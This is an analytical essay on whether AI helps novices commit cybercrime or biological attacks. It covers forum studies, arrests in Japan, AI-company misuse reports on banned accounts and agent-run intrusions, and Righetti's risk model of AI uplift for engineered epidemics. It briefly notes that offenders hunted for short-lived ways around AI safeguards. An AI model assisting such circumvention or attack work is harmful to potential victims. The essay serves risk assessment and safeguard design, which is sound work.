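*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes computer crime in the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of a few fairly skilled people who built their own tools. Later, beginners used tools that others had made, with little idea how those tools worked. Many of the tools were hard to set up, so sellers began charging for help. Eventually the sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell customers the result.

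Some of these services knock a chosen website or person offline for a fee. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) examined leaked and scraped data from three major sellers and concluded that such services were responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks. Customers used them to extort, harass and intimidate people cheaply, without having to learn how the attacks worked.

This suggests that effort had been holding some people back, since customers who could easily have launched the attacks themselves would have had less reason to pay. It doesn't show how many, because a few heavy users may have ordered a large share of the attacks. The popularity of these services is also a poor guide to how many people would do something far worse if it became as easy, because many might knock a rival offline merely out of spite.

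Collier, Clayton and colleagues point out in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that the suppliers of criminal services still do a lot of dull administration and maintenance. In a 2020 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, they explain that much of this work is keeping customers happy, avoiding the police and coping with bans from hosting companies. They compare these workers to low-level drug dealers, who put up with poor conditions in the hope of something better. Hughes and colleagues add that the move to selling services left many workers underpaid, bored and overworked.

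Some offenders will tolerate boredom if they expect to gain money or status. This weakens the claim that tedium alone keeps people out of crime, though a person secretly preparing a single attack has no customers or colleagues to keep them working. Paid services also let a few suppliers do the tedious work for thousands of customers.

### Beginners on criminal forums

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would help novice criminals break into systems and gather information. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from criminal forums. They found nearly 98,000 discussions containing AI-related terms that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later added a sample running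 to July 2026.

They found a lot of interest in AI but little evidence that it was turning beginners into capable offenders. People who could already program said it saved them time, mostly on ordinary software and often in their legitimate jobs. It replaced looking up error messages and copying code from reference sites. Beginners had more trouble, and one user warned that without some knowledge of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke". The novices in Balepur and colleagues' experiment were also weakest at identifying what had broken.

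To commit crimes, beginners mostly kept using ready-made scripts that other people sold or gave away. A tutor adds little for someone who can already download what they want. The finding may not apply to harms that require laboratory work, because the results of that work can't be downloaded.

From 2023, sellers also advertised chatbots made for criminals. Many forum users asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used these products successfully to learn or to build something that worked. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

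Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers for the company, concluded instead that this underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and lowered the barrier for less sophisticated offenders. But its evidence is the range of products on offer, and sellers of criminal tools exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues looked for satisfied customers and found hardly any, which is better evidence about whether beginners gained anything.

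Hughes and colleagues also found that many newcomers valued belonging to a community as much as the knowledge they got from it, and disliked the idea of talking to a machine instead. Gwern said something similar about terrorists, who he thinks join for friendship and status. An AI tutor can't provide the community, friendship or status that these people want.

The pattern changed only partly in 2026. Starting in January, many forum users adopted Claude for programming, as legitimate developers did. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others finished software with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it.

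These forums are open to anyone, so the study misses private groups and more professional criminals. People who had found a profitable use for AI might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that in the past, methods that worked soon led to guides, imitations and things for sale. That is a fair argument about methods many people could use, but the study would still miss a beginner who succeeded once and told nobody.

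### Young offenders in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several suspects who used ChatGPT, most of them teenagers. The details of these cases suggest that AI did not turn children into hackers, despite headlines implying that it did.

| Case | What the suspects could already do | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Three students accused of fraudulently obtaining mobile phone lines | Wrote their own program to automate the work | Made the work more efficient |
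| Boy of 17, accused of taking about 7.25 million customer records from an internet cafe chain in January 2025 | Had programmed since elementary school and won a security award | Helped him write and modify his program |
| Boy of 15, accused of cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service in November 2025 | Had taught himself to program from about fourth grade | Helped him produce a faster version of his program |

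In the first case, The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that the students also bought a vast collection of stolen login details from someone they knew online. They are suspected of making about 7.5 million yen in cryptocurrency. The stolen login details and the students' own program seem to have mattered more than the chatbot.

The 17-year-old's case is the most impressive AI-assisted crime by someone so young, but he was not a beginner. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, aged 18, who denies parts of the allegations. He had taught himself programming from about third grade and once came third in a security contest, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old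 Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*.

The 15-year-old's case shows how reports can overstate what AI did. Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* describes the program in its headline as "ChatGPT-generated malware". But Hiru News quotes the boy as saying he wrote the source code himself and turned to ChatGPT because his version was slow. By that account, he used ChatGPT to rewrite code he already understood. The attack still led the company to suspend the service for more than a month, according to Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*.

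None of these boys needed a tutor to make study bearable. The 15-year-old told police that he enjoyed analysing network communications and had no grudge against the company. The effort of studying can only stop people who find it unpleasant, and some people learn to program for pleasure years before they use the skill to do harm.

An earlier case better fits the fear that AI will help novices commit computer crime. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old man on suspicion of using AI to make a computer virus. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) calls it Japan's first known case of the kind. According to press reports, he had no background in information technology. He seems to have combined output from several AI systems, which is closer to delegating the work than to studying. But police arrested him for making the program,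 not for attacking anyone with it, so the case doesn't show that a novice with AI could carry out a successful attack.

Police are more likely to catch careless offenders. The 17-year-old, for example, announced his attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Novices should be at least as careless, and are probably worse at covering their tracks, so if AI were letting many of them carry out attacks like these, we would expect to see more of them among those arrested. But a handful of cases from one country isn't enough to settle the question, and police would seldom learn of novices who tried and failed.

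In the internet cafe case, the 17-year-old's program circulated in a group chat, and investigators suspect that other people may have taken part, including a boy who was in sixth grade at the time. If they are right, the boy may have needed neither training nor a chatbot, because an acquaintance had already done the work.

### Accounts that AI companies banned

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) contains better examples of people who apparently couldn't have committed their crimes without AI. One sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the seller charged $400 to $1,200 and appeared to depend on AI to develop the ransomware.

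The others were North Korean workers who had got jobs at technology companies by deception. They couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English on their own, but they used AI to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. They evidently didn't learn to program in the process, so they could hold the jobs only as long as they had the AI.

The offenders in these cases delegated the work to AI, and the cases support the claim that AI lets unskilled people do some of what skilled people can do. The main doubt is how much the offenders could have done unaided. A company can see what someone asks its model to do, but a person who hands over all the work may be unable to do it or may just be in a hurry.

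OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, and says that offenders were adding AI to old methods to work faster. This doesn't establish whether AI lets novices carry out old kinds of attack that they couldn't manage before. If it does, the number of capable offenders would grow even though the attacks themselves were not new.

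Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift from early experiments to attackers using AI on an industrial scale. Larsen (2026), a member of the team, says in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that they had for the first time caught a criminal exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with a program they believe AI helped to develop. Hughes and colleagues write that criminals of the kind they study rarely if ever produce such exploits themselves, and they found no credible account on the forums of anyone using AI to find a new flaw. At least one criminal has probably gone further than those on the forums, but Google's case doesn't show that this person was unskilled.

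The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100, combining the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

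Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. It could explain all of it only if riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, became about two and a half times as likely to enter the data between the first and second halves of the year. That is a large change, but we can't rule it out, because Anthropic was improving its detection and chose accounts it had enough detail about. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded.

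Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for around 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled people used the model for about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20.

The correlation is weaker than we would expect if AI only multiplied existing skill, as forum users tend to say. But everyone in the data had already done enough to get banned. Thousands of beginners may have asked a few clumsy questions and given up, and they would not be among the 832. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that an average beginner would get as far with AI as an average expert.

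### One person doing a team's work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In most of the computer crimes it describes, people had AI agents carry out or coordinate the attack instead of asking a chatbot for advice.

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media organizations and others, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. In another case, suspected members of a criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Anthropic says operators like these often don't understand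 the systems they break into and leave the details to the AI.

These cases are strong evidence that AI lets a few people do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that it lets unskilled people do it. Anthropic does not say what the activist could do before using AI. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group it describes were university students in computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. These students already had much of the relevant skill, and AI mainly saved them labor.

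Anthropic also uses "uplift" to mean a gain in the speed, scale or depth of an attack, which its investigators judge without a comparison group that lacked AI. The company says it selected these cases because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical misuse. It can observe only its own models, so its cases leave out people who used a rival's chatbot or ran one on their own computer. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI developer's incentives are more mixed, because dramatic cases make its models look powerful but also make its safeguards look weak.

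### AI in physical attacks

AI agents can't do the physical part of a bombing, so attackers who use AI to help with one have had to do most of the work themselves. On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, and seven people suffered minor injuries. The driver had shot himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack, and OpenAI said the answers contained information already public.

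He was a serving member of the US Army's special forces. His training probably made him much more capable than an ordinary person with the same chatbot, so it is hard to argue that AI gave him skills he lacked. He seems to have used the chatbot much as people had long used search engines.

The bomber who attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had no comparable career. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They also accused an associate, who died before trial, of supplying him with materials. If that is true, the bomber also had help that a chatbot couldn't provide.

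We don't know whether either man would have failed, taken longer or done less damage without AI. A persistent person could have carried out either attack before chatbots existed, since Breivik killed eight people in 2011 with a bomb he had taught himself to build. Investigators reported the use of AI because they found records of it on the attackers' devices or accounts, but those records are evidence only that the attackers consulted it.

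### When patience stops mattering

When an AI agent does the whole job, an offender needs little patience. Anthropic describes one break-in at a software company that took only hours from first access to the theft of large amounts of data. Righetti's figures on how long attackers persist start at one month of effort, so they don't cover attacks this short, but hardly anyone would give up on a task that takes a few hours.

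Delegation may matter more than tutoring for computer crime, because the dependence on AI that worries teachers is no problem for an offender who wants only the result. Hughes and colleagues mention an extreme example, a mainstream image generator that in early 2026 let untrained users produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. In 2023, forum users were paying a dollar a picture for a similar service.

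Breaking into a company is harder to hand over completely to AI. Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous offenders increasingly differ from the rest in how well they organize AI agents to carry out a long attack unsupervised. An offender has to learn how to do that. They also found that people who used only a chat window had about the same risk scores as those with a coding agent, so access to an agent didn't by itself make someone more dangerous.

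But one person can build such a system and others can copy it, as happened with attack services. Anthropic says that free software already reproduces much of what a suspected state-sponsored group built in 2025. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version of this a "crime-gang-in-a-box". By July 2026, they had seen only slight signs of it on the forums they studied, mainly people automating dull administrative work and fake accounts. Anthropic's cases suggest that more capable offenders are some way ahead of the forum users.

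Even then, people have to do some of the work themselves. In Anthropic's cases, humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. Making money was also the obstacle for the forum users who finished their software but couldn't sell it. Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to make money, so this obstacle offers less protection against destructive attacks than against theft.

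Offenders who delegate work to AI need continued access to it, which gives AI companies a chance to interrupt them. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards frustrated many forum users. By late 2024, ways around the safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Having to keep looking for new ones restores some of the tedium that AI had removed for beginners, but it is less of an obstacle to determined offenders. The French-speaking activist's campaign, for example, ran for a month entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers.

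## Estimating how AI help changes the number of capable people

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic, so researchers can only estimate how many people could, whereas they can count hacked companies. Righetti's model covers only attacks in which someone working alone or in a very small group makes and releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. He built it to estimate how much more likely such an epidemic would become if a trial found that AI had made a given share of beginners competent.

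He divides people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in STEM subjects, and everyone else. For each group,

capable people = *N* × *L* × *O*

attempts by capable people per year = *N* × *L* × *O* × *R*

where *N* is the number of people who could afford to try, *L* is the share who could do the laboratory work, *O* is the share of those whom nobody would catch or stop, and *R* is the intent rate. Adding up the attempts in all three groups and multiplying by the chance that a released virus would take off, which he puts at about 20%, gives the yearly chance of an epidemic.

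The effort barrier is part of *L*. To estimate it, Righetti drew partly on experts' guesses about how likely people are to succeed after a given number of months, which he combined with his perseverance curve. Someone who would need a year to succeed but would quit after two months therefore counts as incapable.

In his main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that national security judges score 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

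| Righetti's summary values, before and after AI help | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get through without being caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

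The share who get through stays the same in the table because Righetti assumes that the newcomers would be less able than the few who can do the work today, and that this would roughly cancel the benefit of better plans. He also guesses that AI would double biologists' success rate, and that more people without doctorates would try once their chances improved.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

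| | Before | After AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Capable people, expert reviewers' median | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, all reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

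Righetti estimates that the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thinks are less likely to try to cause one. The reviewers expected a smaller rise, though the ranges are so wide that the difference means little. They had read a draft of his reasoning, so their broad agreement supports his estimate less than independent estimates would have. Even so, some disagreed so much about individual inputs that their ranges didn't overlap.

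The starting figure of 89,000 is also very uncertain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their specialty, while others thought most beginners could do it with online resources.

### Where the increase comes from

Multiplying out the summary values shows which group accounts for the rise. The figures below are attempts by capable people per 1,000 years, rounded.

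| | Before | After AI help | After, with intent rates unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 2.0 | 43.6 | 21.8 |
| Everyone else | 0.7 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Total | 8.7 | 68.8 | 40.4 |

In this model, AI help raises the rate of attempts about eightfold, from one every 115 years to one every 15. Biologists' share falls from 70% to 18% and science graduates' share rises from about 23% to 63%, so most of the danger would come from people with some scientific training rather than from experts.

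If intent rates stayed the same, the total would rise a little under fivefold. Much of the result therefore depends on the guess that better odds would tempt more people to try, which no laboratory trial can test. Ability and intent interact strongly in Righetti's simulations. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

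The size of the rise also depends on how capable biologists already are. Righetti cites an earlier panel of 12 experts who gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success, far above his 20%. If the true figure were 65% and AI didn't improve it, the total would rise only about three and a half times, because the starting risk would be higher.

Another assumption is that a virus is equally likely to cause an epidemic whoever makes it. The reviewers doubted this, and one expected biologists to be able to cause hundreds of times as much harm as science graduates. If a virus made by someone without a doctorate were half as likely to cause an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic would rise by a factor of about five and a half instead of eight.

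Multiplying these point values gives about 152,000 capable people before AI help, but Righetti reports 89,000. His totals come from simulations that draw each input at random from a range, and when the ranges are this skewed, the typical result can be far from the product of the point values. Likewise, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would be 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000.

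His tables are also inconsistent. In the body of his report, 0.05% of people without science degrees could do the laboratory work, half the figure in the summary, and 26% of people without doctorates succeed, instead of 33%. The summary also labels its 67% and 33% figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", though the model uses them as the share who succeed. Anyone who took the label literally would calculate a rise of more than fourteenfold.

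### How the model treats people who give up

If Righetti's intent rates apply to everyone in each group, and not only to people capable of succeeding, about 2.6 people a year worldwide would spend at least a month seriously trying to make such a virus. Only about 1 in 300 of them would be capable of carrying it through, so nearly all would fail without anyone noticing. This could mean that the effort barrier and the other obstacles work very well, or that the intent rates are too high. One reviewer thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without a science degree would make a meaningful attempt.

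The test that defines the scenario hardly measures persistence, because participants would have three months, a budget and a financial incentive to succeed, and most would probably stay to the end. Righetti adds the full 10 percentage points to the science graduates' success rate, but on his curve only about 32% of attackers who put in a month would last three. If those who quit sooner gained nothing, the average gain would be 3.2 points instead of 10. Changing only that number in the summary table would cut the rise in attempts by capable people from eightfold to a little under fivefold.

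This correction may be too large, since people who kept going for a year might gain more than 10 points, and AI might stop some of the others from quitting. But it shows how a trial that pays people to persist can overstate AI's effect on unpaid people.

The model also treats ability and intent as unrelated within each group, so a science graduate who wants to kill people is as likely to succeed as any other science graduate. Amodei would expect would-be misusers to be less capable, but that matters little here if AI gives them the same 10-point gain as other graduates. If AI mostly helps disciplined people, as some of the education trials suggest, and would-be misusers are less disciplined, a 10-point gain among ordinary volunteers would overstate the gain among would-be misusers.

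### Has AI reached the threshold?

The AI models of mid-2025 almost certainly hadn't raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, but doubling 6.6% would add less than 10 points. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards gives a slightly better result for AI. Its estimate of the ratio between the success rates with and without AI is 1.32 for the core tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35. On a base of 6.6%, that would mean a gain of about 2 points and at most 9.

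Righetti's threshold is also harder to reach than the trial's result suggests. It requires people to buy their own supplies and complete one continuous project, neither of which Active Site's participants had to do. But participants in his test would have three months instead of eight weeks, and all would have science degrees, while most of Active Site's were undergraduates.

We don't yet know whether the models of late 2026 reach the threshold, because Active Site hasn't published its later rounds. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the group without AI stayed at 6.6%, even the 2030 figure would be a gain of only about 4 points. But forecasters have underestimated AI before. In the institute's earlier survey, most participants thought AI wouldn't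 match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

That test result shows why it is hard to go from what AI can do to what people can do with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that the connection is too complex for a workable direct formula. In its method, experts estimate each input to a risk model, given the hardest test task an AI system can reliably solve. This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but experts can be badly wrong. The virologists in the later survey had expected 40% of the people with AI to complete Active Site's core tasks.

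### What forecasters expect

The survey by Williams and colleagues gives a broader estimate than Righetti's because it covers any human-caused epidemic, including an accidental one, that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus of the kind in Righetti's model, and to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

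These answers aren't very consistent. AI that makes half of all non-experts capable ought to be far more dangerous than AI that does well on a written test, yet the median forecast for it was slightly lower. The later survey began after AI had passed the test, so we might have expected a median of around 1.5%, but its 77 respondents still gave 0.3%. They were mostly different people from the first group and may never have thought the test so important. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to rely on any single conditional forecast.

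Of the 65 people who gave a second estimate after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of all initial estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

If a future trial found a fivefold gain, with 25% of people completing the core tasks with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.7%. That 20-point gain would add about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, whereas a 10-point gain in Righetti's model adds 0.9. The tasks in the trial are easier than the project in his model, which may explain much of the difference. The forecasters may also have expected fewer people to try.

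None of these estimates covers organized groups in much detail. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by Mauroni, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. They think the field is "overly focused" on lone attackers and neglects states and terrorist groups. Righetti chose lone non-experts partly because groups with moderate resources can plausibly do this already, so AI would help them less. That choice is sensible for measuring the effect of AI, but it means his 1% is not the total risk.

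### Safeguards, materials and honest learners

Righetti's scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody took precautions. Using a US government figure for the value of a life, he puts the loss at about $100 billion, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's rules. He thinks such a risk calls for action without overreaction, and compares safeguards on AI to making seatbelts mandatory instead of banning cars.

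The surveyed experts expected that, if AI enabled half of non-experts to succeed, two precautions together would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. The first was to keep the most advanced models under their developers' control, with strong protection against misuse. The second was to legally require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check customers and orders.

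In Righetti's model, these measures affect different terms. Safeguards on AI limit the rise in *L*, so even perfect ones would only bring the rate back to 8.7 attempts by capable people per 1,000 years. Controls on materials reduce *O*. If they stopped half of the people who now get through, they would halve the number of such attempts with or without AI. They would also work against biologists who never needed a tutor, and against people who run a model on their own computers, where a company can't add safeguards later. The Belfer Center proposes screening all DNA orders above a certain length and licensing sensitive laboratory equipment. Licensing would burden small laboratories and hobbyists that have nothing to do with AI.

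Companies can't wait for a trial to show that safeguards are necessary. In his post for METR, Righetti points out that safeguards take months to build, and that using them early lets developers reduce the number of harmless scientific questions the models refuse. Those refusals will hinder research more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. Amodei writes that regulation should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". The companies' own filters could also meet that standard.

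The model gives a rough limit on the burden worth accepting from safeguards. Its $100 billion a year is about $450 for each of the 220 million people it covers. Safeguards that removed the whole increase in risk would be worthwhile if refusals, delays and missed discoveries cost those people less than that on average. Using the reviewers' figures, the limit would be about half that. Most people never ask an AI system about laboratory work and would lose nothing, so the cost would fall heavily on the few who do.

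One way to reduce it is to give trained biologists fuller access, as Anthropic does for approved organizations. If safeguards worked perfectly on everyone except the 150,000 people with doctorates, attempts by capable people would rise by about 70% instead of eightfold. This works because there are few biologists, even though giving one biologist full access adds about 19 times as much risk in the model as giving it to one science graduate.

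A rule like that would be hard on people teaching themselves. Even after Righetti doubles the intent rate, only about one science graduate in 17 million would try to make such a virus in a given year. In a group of 20 million graduates, with about one would-be misuser, a filter that wrongly blocked one in 1,000 would turn away 20,000 honest people a year. Blocking only long troubleshooting conversations, while still answering general questions, would spare most of them. But a beginner whose harmless experiment keeps failing needs that kind of conversation, and is less likely than a professional to have a colleague to ask.
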